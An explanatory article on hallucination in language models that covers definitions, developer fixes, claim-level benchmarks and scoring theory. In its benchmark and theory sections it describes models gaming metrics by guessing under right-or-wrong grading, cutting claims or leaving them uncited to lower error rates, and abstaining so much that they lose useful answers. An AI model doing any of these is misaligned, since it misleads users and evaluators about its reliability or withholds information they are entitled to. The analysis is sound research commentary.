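# Reducing unsupported claims in AI-generated text: hedging, quotation and tighter grounding, and what they achieve

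## What counts as an unsupported claim, and the usual fixes

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. People use these programs to summarise documents, answer questions and draft reports. Some of the output is unsupported, such as a date that appears in no record or a finding that is missing from the cited study. This is commonly called hallucination.

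Developers recommend having the model hedge or decline to answer, quote its source word for word, or use only that source. They also recommend having a person or software check the figures, names and references in the draft. Any of these can reduce the number of hallucinations in a test. The reduction is good if the text has become better supported, but less so if the text has only become shorter or vaguer, or if the error has moved to a place the test does not cover.

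An *unsupported claim* is a checkable statement that the given source, or the evidence at hand, does not back up, even if the statement is true. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026), a pilot in cardiovascular medicine, uses nearly the same test, counting a claim as unsupported when its warrant is missing from the material the model may use. The word "checkable" excludes sentences that state no facts, which some annotation schemes label separately. Support also comes in degrees. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination-detection research, describes one scheme in which evidence may fully support a claim, partly support it, refute it or be irrelevant to it.

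### Support and truth

Researchers often use "faithfulness" for whether a source supports a claim and "factuality" for whether the claim is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts this usage but notes that some authors treat the source as the standard of fact, which merges the two.

A claim can be true but unsupported. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a news article about asylum seekers in the European Union that mentions a "Mr Juncker". The summarising model wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article. The researchers found 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries, and 862 of them could not be inferred from the article. About half of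 these (441) were true, and the other 421 were either false or impossible to confirm online. The model, BART, is old, and the proportion may not hold for current models.

A claim can also be supported by its source and still be false. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. He told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Their answers would have passed a check for support because they matched the source.

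An unsupported claim may be absent from the source or may conflict with it. Juncker's first name is only absent. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of machine-written summaries, gives an example of conflict. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary stating that water is odourless is unfaithful, even though it is correct.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn these distinctions into two rules for grading an answer against a reference. The faithfulness rule flags the answer if it contains any claim the reference does not establish. The factual rule flags it only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is specific and untrue. The rules give the same result for a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference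 lacks, which only the faithfulness rule flags.

That one case can dominate a measurement. The researchers had a person label 900 answers by the factual rule, then gave the same answers to several model judges, which are language models that grade another model's text. The person accepted 147 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 as hallucinated when given a prompt in the style of the faithfulness rule, and 40 when the prompt stated the factual rule. This was the most extreme pairing; on the same answers, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 and 24. The faithfulness rule is usually the right one for a summary, but a fix that removes true background will look like a large success under that rule and may show no benefit under the factual rule.

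### How a model comes to write such claims

A model acquires most of what it can reproduce in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the statements in that text aren't labelled true or false. A model learns spelling well because it follows regular patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. If the birthday is rare or missing in the training text, the model can still produce a date, because sentences about birthdays usually continue with one.

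Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Later training can teach a model to withhold an answer when unsure, though most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance.

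A model can make this kind of error even when it stores the fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had got wrong and asked them again with different wording, instructions and settings. The model answered some correctly at least once, which showed that it could produce the fact, and got the others wrong every time. Existing remedies worked far better on the first group, which suggests that changing the instructions can recover a fact the model stores but can do much less when the model doesn't store it.

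An obvious fix is to supply the missing fact by giving the model documents along with the question. *Grounding* means tying what the model writes to a particular source text, and fetching documents does not achieve this by itself. The documents may be stale, irrelevant or incomplete, as *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) points out. The model's memory can also conflict with the supplied text, and *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) investigates what determines which one the model follows, including how much authority the text appears to carry. The model may also fill gaps in the text from memory. In *MemoReason* (2026), models given a document without the needed evidence seemed somewhat more likely to answer anyway when the subject was real than when it was invented, although the difference was not statistically significant. A draft about a document may therefore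 mix the document's contents, the model's memory and plausible guesses, all in the same tone.

### What developers advise

*Reduce hallucinations*, a guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, presents the common fixes as instructions that developers can add to a prompt.

The first is permission to say "I don't know". In the guide, this chiefly means *abstention*, which is declining to answer or leaving a claim out; the sample wording has the model state that it lacks the information for a confident assessment. A model given this permission may also *hedge*, which means using a word or phrase such as "probably" or "may" to express less certainty about a claim.

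Researchers disagree about how to treat a hedged error. Kim and colleagues would reserve "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence and count hedged answers separately, along with abstentions. Only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited define the term as a confident or plausible error. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a study of image descriptions, instead has annotators ignore expressions of uncertainty and judge the underlying claim. Adding "possibly" to a false statement therefore removes a hallucination under Kim and colleagues' definition but not under these annotation rules.

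For documents longer than roughly 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Anthropic advises having the model first extract *verbatim quotes*, which are words copied exactly from the source, and then work from them. Ordinary software can check that the quotes match the source. The model can also look for quotes after writing a draft. It searches for one to support each claim and retracts any claim for which it finds none, leaving empty brackets in its place.

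The guide's advanced techniques also include the *source-only instruction*, which restricts the model to the supplied documents. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models answered questions with no facts supplied. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.035 under a strict source-only prompt and 0.299 on the same questions under a permissive prompt. The instruction suppressed correct recall along with everything else. The drop in score could be quite different when the models are given the right facts, which this comparison does not measure.

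Anthropic writes that giving a model permission to say "I don't know" can "drastically reduce" false information, but gives no measurement for this or any other technique on the page. In an older guide, *Minimizing hallucinations*, Anthropic was more guarded about comparing two outputs for inconsistencies, and told developers to check the method's accuracy on their own examples because success varies with the task. In Anthropic's announcement of a citations feature, the head of a financial software firm credits the feature with cutting "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%. This is a customer's testimonial and should be given only that much weight. The figure also combines formatting errors with invented content, which is a different problem, and it is unclear from the quotation what the 10% is a share of.

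### One sentence, four fixes

An invented example shows which errors each instruction can fix. Suppose the source is a study in which the blood pressure of 212 adults taking a drug fell by an average of 6 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit) over 12 weeks. The study had no control group of comparable people who didn't take the drug. The model's draft reads: "The drug lowers patients' blood pressure by 8 mmHg."

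The sentence has three faults. The figure is wrong. The verb "lowers" implies a cause, but the study had no control group, so the fall might have come from a change of diet, or from the tendency of people who enrol with high readings to have lower ones later. And "patients" widens the population from 212 adults, followed for 12 weeks, to anyone who might take the drug. *HalluPeer* (2026), a test built around scientific peer reviews, has matching categories called number, reasoning error and overgeneralization. Only the wrong figure contradicts the source. The causal claim and the wider population go beyond it, but could be true. If a controlled trial later found a fall of 8 mmHg in patients generally, the draft would be true, but this source would still not support it.

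A model given permission to be unsure may hedge or abstain. If it hedges, it may write "The drug may lower patients' blood pressure by about 8 mmHg." The weaker causal claim is an improvement, but the figure is still wrong, the population is still too broad, and the reader cannot tell which part of the sentence the "may" qualifies. If the model abstains and writes that it cannot tell what the drug does to blood pressure, it removes all three faults, but also the 6 mmHg, the 212 adults and the 12 weeks, which the source did support. The model may also change nothing, because permission to admit doubt has no effect on an 8 that it produced without any sign of doubt.

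Extracting quotes first puts the words "fell by 6 mmHg on average in 212 adults" in front of the model before it drafts, which will probably correct the figure. It helps less with the causal claim, because the model can copy the quote perfectly and still write beneath it that the drug lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg. In a real paper, the missing control group may be mentioned only in the methods section, pages away from the result, so a quote of the result alone leaves it out. The reader gets a longer text and has to notice that "fell" is a weaker claim than "lowers".

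The effect of the retraction rule depends largely on how finely the model divides the sentence. If the model treats the sentence as a single claim, no quote supports it, so the model removes it and leaves only a pair of brackets. If the model checks the amount, the cause and the people separately, it can correct the 8 and drop the rest. But the model has to judge for itself whether a quote supports a claim. If it judged leniently, it would accept "fell by 6 mmHg" as support for "the drug lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg", and the draft would use a real quotation to back a causal claim that the study cannot support.

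The source-only instruction helps if the 8 came from the model's memory, perhaps of another trial of a similar drug, but not if the model simply miscopied the number. It is also poorly suited to the other two faults, which came from inferring too much from the document rather than from adding outside facts. The instruction also deprives the reader of any sound background the model could have added, such as whether anyone has run a controlled trial of the drug, or whether a fall of 6 mmHg matters to health. A check of figures after drafting would find the 8 quickly but would miss the problems with "lowers" and "patients".

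A sound version is easy to write: "Blood pressure fell by 6 mmHg on average in 212 adults over 12 weeks; because the study had no control group, it cannot show whether the drug was the cause." This is more specific than the draft and contains no hedge. A capable model might write it under any of these instructions, or under none, so the example shows only what each instruction requires.

Several kinds of evidence bear on what models actually do. Theory derives consequences from stated assumptions. Kalai and colleagues note, for instance, that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so a low error rate cannot be the only goal. Such arguments cannot establish how large an effect is in practice. Controlled experiments can measure this by running the same task with and without a fix, provided that the researchers count the correct statements lost as well as the errors removed.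 Reader studies test whether people notice a hedge or open a citation, and whether either changes what they believe. Audits check published text and the output of working products against the sources. They can show how often faults reach the public, but usually not which instruction, if any, would have prevented them.

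## How unsupported claims are counted, and how current models score

A long answer usually mixes supported and unsupported statements, so researchers split it into claims and grade each one rather than judging the whole answer right or wrong. Min and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called FActScore, and many later tests are variations on it.

### Counting claim by claim

The evaluator first has a model split the text into short statements that each assert one thing and make sense on their own. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about her birthplace and another about her prizes. The evaluator then gathers evidence for each claim from a fixed document, such as a Wikipedia article, or from a web search. A model judge compares the claim with the evidence and labels it, for instance as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The score is the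 share of claims that the evidence supports.

Weak evidence can make a score inaccurate. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE, a widely used successor to FActScore. For each claim, a model writes a search query and reads the short extracts that Google returns, repeating this five times before deciding whether the claim is supported. An extract is only a few lines of a page, so it can miss the table or footnote that supports a true claim, or contain an ambiguous phrase that seems to confirm a false one.

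The researchers built a judge that downloads whole pages and PDFs. It searches for up to five rounds, stopping early if a model rates the evidence as sufficient. Software then selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most, and the judge checks whether the cited source is real and correctly identified, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

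To check the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims by hand. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The new judge matched their agreed labels 87.9% of the time, and SAFE matched them 81.8% of the time. So the new judge differs from people on about one such verdict in eight, at least on this small sample of research questions. That hardly matters when two models are 30 points apart, but it could change the order of two models that are 3 points apart, particularly if the judge errs more often on one model's style of writing.

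### Inconclusive, evasive and vague claims

Evaluators also have to choose whether to leave inconclusive claims out of the total or count them against the model, and the choice can change the result substantially. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents small models trained on synthetic text derived from Wikipedia, reports a test that asked models what they knew about 500 Wikipedia subjects and checked the answers against the articles. With inconclusive claims left out, its own Baguettotron-MoE scored 81.7%, about level with the 82.6% of a rival, OLMoE. With those claims in the total, Baguettotron-MoE scored 46.3% and OLMoE 33.4%.

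Inconclusive claims may still be true. Baguettotron-MoE learned from text based on these articles, so its claims are more likely to appear in them. The 13-point gap therefore partly measures how well each model's training text matched the evidence.

The model that extracted the claims sometimes treated the polite opening of a refusal as a statement of fact. For example, an answer that began by saying it was afraid it didn't know produced the claim that "the speaker is afraid". These claims made up about 6% of all those extracted, and the judge labelled most of them inconclusive. They have almost no effect on the score if the evaluator ignores inconclusive claims, but if the evaluator counts them, they lower the score and so penalize the model for admitting ignorance. Suppose 100 extracted claims include 46 supported ones and 6 that came from refusals in this way. Deleting the 6 raises the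 score from 46% to 49%, although the answers are no more informative about the subject.

A model that declines a subject makes no factual claims about it, so the share of claims that are correct should be reported alongside the share of subjects answered. On 600 subjects from outside the synthetic training set, Baguettotron-MoE declined 67% and got 62% of its checkable claims right on the rest. OLMoE declined 7% and got 81% right. OLMoE therefore scored 19 points higher while answering nearly three times as many subjects.

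Vague claims inflate a model's score. If a person was born on 14 March 1879, "born in the nineteenth century" is a supported claim and counts as much as the full date. Vague sentences also contain fewer claims that could be unsupported. None of the three claims in the earlier draft sentence about the blood-pressure drug is supported, while "Blood pressure changed during the study" makes one claim, which is supported, and so scores 100%.

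How a hedge affects the score depends on the instructions for extracting claims. If the extractor drops the "may" from "may lower blood pressure by 8 mmHg", the hedge makes no difference. If the extractor keeps it, a lenient judge can accept the claim just because the effect is possible.

### The arithmetic of saying less

Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported. A model told to leave out anything doubtful cuts 30 claims, of which 15 are unsupported. This leaves 70 claims, 5 of them unsupported, so the unsupported share falls from 20% to 7%, but the draft also loses 15 supported claims. The table compares this with two other ways of revising the draft.

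| Version of the draft | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Error share | Supported minus unsupported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 20% | 60 |
| 30 claims cut, 15 of them unsupported | 65 | 5 | 7% | 60 |
| The same 15 errors corrected, nothing cut | 95 | 5 | 5% | 90 |
| Only 10 safe claims kept | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

The model did better than chance at choosing which claims to remove. Removing 30 claims at random would have taken out about 6 unsupported ones and left the unsupported share at 20%. Whether the shortened draft is better than the original depends on how much harm an unsupported claim does. If each unsupported claim cancels out one supported claim, both drafts score 60. If it does more harm than that, as it might in a medical leaflet, the shortened draft is better.

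The error share is almost the same whether the errors are cut or corrected, although the corrected draft has 30 more supported claims. It also ranks the nearly empty draft first. Researchers usually guard against this by also reporting *recall*, the share of the relevant facts that the text includes. Fan and colleagues acknowledge the problem but handle it differently, by grading five randomly chosen claims from each response. This stops long responses from dominating the average, but it doesn't measure what a response left out. Five random claims would contain one error on average if taken from the original draft and about a third of an error if taken from the shortened draft, so the shortened draft would still appear much better.

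Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, examined whether published fixes work by making models say less. They applied six methods to three models that describe pictures. The methods change how a model chooses its next word, without retraining it. Using two sets of test pictures, they measured how often a description named something not in the picture and how much of the picture's content it covered.

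On one of the models, LLaVA-NeXT, errors and coverage tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.73 on one set of pictures and 0.70 on the other (1 would be a perfect correlation). The method with the lowest error rate on the second set, AFTER, also covered less of the pictures. Two methods produced longer descriptions with more correct objects and more invented ones. None of the six methods both reduced errors and covered more than the unmodified model.

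Two methods, CAAC and CEI, reduced errors on the first set without losing coverage, so saying less doesn't account for every gain. Members of the same research group developed both, so an independent repeat would be useful. The correlations also rest on very few points, because the study compared only six methods and an unmodified model. All three models have about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The study didn't test the kind of instructions Anthropic recommends, and it does not establish why each method behaves as it does. It provides stronger evidence that a falling error rate can mislead than it does about any particular fix for written reports.

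A model can also make fewer errors while saying more. Fan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 legal questions at several levels of reasoning effort, which is how much the model reasons before it answers. With no reasoning, their sample contained 1,267 claims, of which 46.4% were hallucinated. At the highest level, it contained 1,477 claims, of which 25.7% were hallucinated. Sound claims rose from about 680 to about 1,100, and hallucinated ones fell by about 200. However, the medium level did worse than the low one, and Claude Opus 4.5 made more claims at higher effort with almost no change in its hallucination rate.

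### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

The published hallucination rates of current models often use a denominator that readers would not expect. The clearest case is AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis with expert-level factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. The model must answer from memory, without documents or web search, and the prompt instructs it to answer only if it is confident (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Another model then sorts the answers into four classes. For example, when a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I am not certain" counts as not attempted.

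The test has two main formulas:

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, which affects how sure a model should be before it answers. The hallucination rate excludes the questions the model answered correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest.

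Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures is the share it gets wrong, about 12 questions in every 100. Its hallucination rate is that share divided by the share it doesn't get fully right, 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be between 51% and 63%. About one in eight of Fable's answers is false, though a reader could easily take the 57% to mean that more than half are.

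Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That is 4% of the questions it fails to get right, so it gives at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its net score is not among the three highest, the lowest of which is 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, a net score of 64 would require about 65% accuracy. Per 100 questions, Carbon therefore gets at most about 65 right and answers between 1 and 4 wrongly, while Fable gets 79 right and answers 12 wrongly.

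Carbon makes fewer errors than Fable. The published rates differ by a factor of about 14, but Fable gives only between 3 and 9 times as many wrong answers. Fable also answers at least 14 more questions correctly. Someone who can easily check answers would probably prefer Fable, though Carbon might suit someone who can't.

A model can also learn more and get a worse rate because of this denominator. Suppose Fable learned the answers to the 9 questions in 100 that it now skips or gets only partly right. It would have 88 right answers and the same 12 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%.

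Conversely, a model can get a low rate while knowing very little. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the current version, 8%. In June 2026, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B as lowest, at 1%. Models of this size can store few expert-level facts, so they almost certainly get these rates by declining to answer. Declining is useful, but it does not make them good sources of information.

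A model that never answered would get a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested, because only three scored above zero. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Readers also cannot compare net scores across versions, because version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, half the original number. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and Fable now scores 67. This 62-point gap probably understates the progress.

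### HalluHard and required citations

AA-Omniscience tests short answers, but people often want explanations with sources. HalluHard, the test for which Fan and colleagues built their judge, starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

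For most of the test, the hallucination rate is the share of cited, checkable claims that fail. Claims without a citation are not counted, so a model could improve its rate by leaving its least supported claims uncited. For coding, the judge instead looks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and a single invention makes the whole response count as hallucinated. The table gives the February 2026 results, in per cent, for the two models tested both with and without web search. The average combines rates measured per claim with the coding rate, which is measured per response.

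| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with web search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average of any configuration, at about 30%. Search helped a great deal with research and medical questions. It made no difference for GPT-5.2 on legal questions, and Opus did slightly worse on coding with search. Both models now have successors, so these figures describe the start of 2026, not the best now possible.

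On research questions, Opus 4.5 gave a wrong or non-existent reference for 38.6% of its claims without search and 7.0% with it. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Most of the errors that remained with search came with a genuine reference, so a reader who checked only that the paper existed would miss them. Fan and colleagues say this is partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found.

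Errors also carried over within a conversation. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later. Error rates generally rose from turn to turn where the researchers required citations, but fell in coding, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### Tests against a supplied document, and why rankings disagree

Other tests supply the facts and check only whether the model keeps to them. Google DeepMind released one of these, FACTS Grounding, in December 2024. It gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that can be answered from it. Language models then judge the responses. They first reject any response that does not adequately address the request, such as a short, evasive one, even if the document supports everything in it. They then check whether the document supports everything in the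 remaining responses.

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells AI tools for searching and answering questions from documents, has tracked how often models add unsupported content to summaries. The April 2025 edition of its *Hallucination Leaderboard* lists each model's hallucination rate, answer rate and average summary length. The last two figures help readers notice when a model has achieved a low hallucination rate by refusing documents or writing very little. Length is only a rough guide, because padding can make a summary longer and a short summary can still contain everything important.

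A model's position on Vectara's leaderboard can change even if the model doesn't, because Vectara has since changed both the documents and the grading method. It introduced a larger and harder set of documents when models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were current. The original leaderboard relied on a specialised detection model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper on Vectara's work, points to limitations in such detectors and introduces FaithJudge, a model judge that uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations. The enhanced leaderboard built on FaithJudge also covers answering questions from documents and turning data into text.

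Leading detectors can disagree about the same summary, and *FaithBench* contains only such cases, labeled by human experts. The summaries came from ten models in eight families, so one company's writing style does not explain the disagreements. When two models score close together on a leaderboard, a different detector could well reverse their order.

The choice of questions can matter even more. Fan and colleagues report that models in the GPT-5 family reached a hallucination rate of about 1% without using the web on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without web search averaged 71.8%. The tests also differ in their judges and citation rules, so difficulty can't explain the whole gap. The gap is still large enough that a statement such as "this model hallucinates 1% of the time" is meaningless unless it names the test.

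Rankings also disagree because the tests measure different abilities. AA-Omniscience rewards stored knowledge and a willingness to decline. Summarising depends less on either, because the facts are in the document and the model rarely has a reason to refuse. Fan and colleagues argue that document tests partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to stay within the document. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts would learn more from a document test than from Fable's recall score, but the recall score would be more useful to someone choosing a model for a question-answering service without search.

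### Scoring support and usefulness together

Some newer tests require an answer to be both complete and supported, so that a model gains nothing by omitting the difficult parts. In one evaluation listed in Artificial Analysis' methodology, on long medical records, an answer passes only if at least two of three judges find that it is complete and that no claim in it contradicts the record. As stated, that rule would allow an invented detail about something the record does not cover.

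Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis built from tasks supplied by the legal AI company Harvey, closes that gap. Each of its 120 tasks gives a model a set of case documents and asks for a piece of legal work, such as a memo or a summary of witness testimony. Three model judges check the work against every item in a rubric of 44 to 90 requirements. Two other judges look for hallucinations. The first lists statements that contradict the documents, attribute to them something they don't contain, or give specifics about the case that have no basis in the record. The second rechecks each listed statement and removes any that were wrongly flagged.

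A task earns credit from each judge who finds that the work meets every item on the rubric. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets the rubric. Minor hallucinations are reported but don't affect the score. The shortened draft in the earlier example could not benefit from this rule, because cutting a required point fails the rubric. Abandoned and empty submissions also score zero, but they are left out of the separate count of hallucinations per task, so a model could still improve that figure by giving up on difficult cases.

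Under an all-or-nothing rule, work that misses one item out of 55 scores the same as work that misses all of them, so Artificial Analysis also publishes rates that allow one or two misses. A model judge makes the final decision about each hallucination, so one mistaken finding can reduce a good piece of work's score to zero. The hallucination check covers only the supplied documents, not citations to case law or statutes, so a memo could contain an invented precedent without being scored zero.

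## What theory says about guessing, abstaining and hedging

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. In the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never a model's best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

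"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares a model that admits when it is unsure with a similar one that always guesses. The guessing model scores higher on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, even though it is the only one of the two that makes false statements. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper are graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Grading without partial credit also favours specific guesses. A model that answers "30 September" to a question about a date may score a point, while "sometime in autumn" probably won't.

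The proof shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not that test scores cause current models to hallucinate. Whether they do also depends on how closely developers train their models towards these tests. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance.

### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has probability *p* of being right, then answering earns on average:

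Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the stated threshold. The table shows the result for a model with 60% confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Points lost for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
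| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

For a threshold of 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. The error would matter in a real test because a penalty of 2 puts the break-even point at two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would gain by answering a question it had been instructed to decline.

The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it rewards answering at any confidence above 50%, which is probably too low a threshold for a medical reference. A model that answers 100 questions at 51% confidence can expect 51 right answers and 49 wrong ones, for a net gain of 2 points over abstaining.

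Kalai and colleagues want thresholds added to the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the existing ones. Stating the threshold also lets one model do best at every threshold, because it can answer more freely when the penalty for errors is low. The researchers accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, which varies too much between users to standardise. Their three categories also don't separate minor errors from dangerous ones.

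### Calibration and discrimination

The threshold rule assumes that a model can accurately estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence for every answer, and 60% of its answers are right. It has perfect *calibration*, because its stated confidence matches its success rate, but no *discrimination*, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. With a threshold of 0.5 it answers every question, and with a threshold of 0.75 it answers none.

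Researchers often measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5, which the 60% model gets, is no better than chance. A model that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but be badly calibrated. Its developer could fix the calibration by relabelling the scores, since they are already in the right order, but no relabelling could raise the 60% model's AUROC.

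Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated how many right answers a model must discard to reduce errors when its confidence scores separate right from wrong answers poorly. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, with confidence scores that were higher on average for right answers but overlapped heavily. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, leaving the overlap as the only problem. With an AUROC of 0.71, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its right answers to cut errors from 25% to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

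Both error rates are shares of all the questions, including those the model declines. Per 100 questions, the model begins with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and ends with 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 unanswered. About one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong. With the same simulated scores, cutting that to one in twenty would discard more than 90% of the right answers, although this figure depends on the extreme end of an invented distribution.

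The simulated AUROC is in line with published results. Yona and colleagues found that values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. One method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Some of these models are several generations old, so current ones may be better at separating their errors from their correct answers.

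The researchers believe that models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at recognising which facts they lack. They cite results from the SimpleQA Verified test, where most models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while those with fewer errors declined often and lost right answers as a result. No model on their chart had both many right answers and few errors.

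The chart uses results from 2025, so it cannot show whether newer models have entered that corner. Claude Fable 5.2 has moved a long way towards it on a different test, AA-Omniscience. But reaching the corner would not refute the researchers' view, because a model that knew every answer would get there without any ability to spot its own errors. How a model handles questions it can't answer is more revealing, and Fable gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. This fits the view that models' knowledge has grown faster than their awareness of its limits.

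### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose that an unsure model should answer with a hedge. Like Kim and colleagues, they would count only confident errors as hallucinations. They want each hedge to match the model's internal uncertainty about that answer, a property they call *faithful uncertainty*.

To measure faithfulness, researchers ask the model the same question many times. The model's internal confidence in an answer is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. Suppose a model gives 1874 as a minor composer's birth year, and six of ten repeated answers agree while four give other years. Its internal confidence is 0.6. A second model, acting as judge, then estimates from the wording alone how likely a reader would think it is that the answer is true. If the model stated the year flatly, the judge might estimate 1.0, a gap of 0.4. Faithfulness is 1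 minus the average gap over all the claims in a response, so this answer would score 0.6. Adding "I think, but I'm not certain" would narrow the gap. On a version of the measure that weights all confidence levels equally, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

The researchers argue that reaching this goal is easier than eliminating errors, because checking it requires only information inside the model. A model can detect that its answers vary without determining which is true.

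Suppose, however, that a model has 100 answers at 60% confidence, and 60 of them are right. If it declines to give any of them, the reader loses 60 right answers. If it hedges all 100, the reader gets the 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, but the hallucination count is zero because the definition excludes hedged errors.

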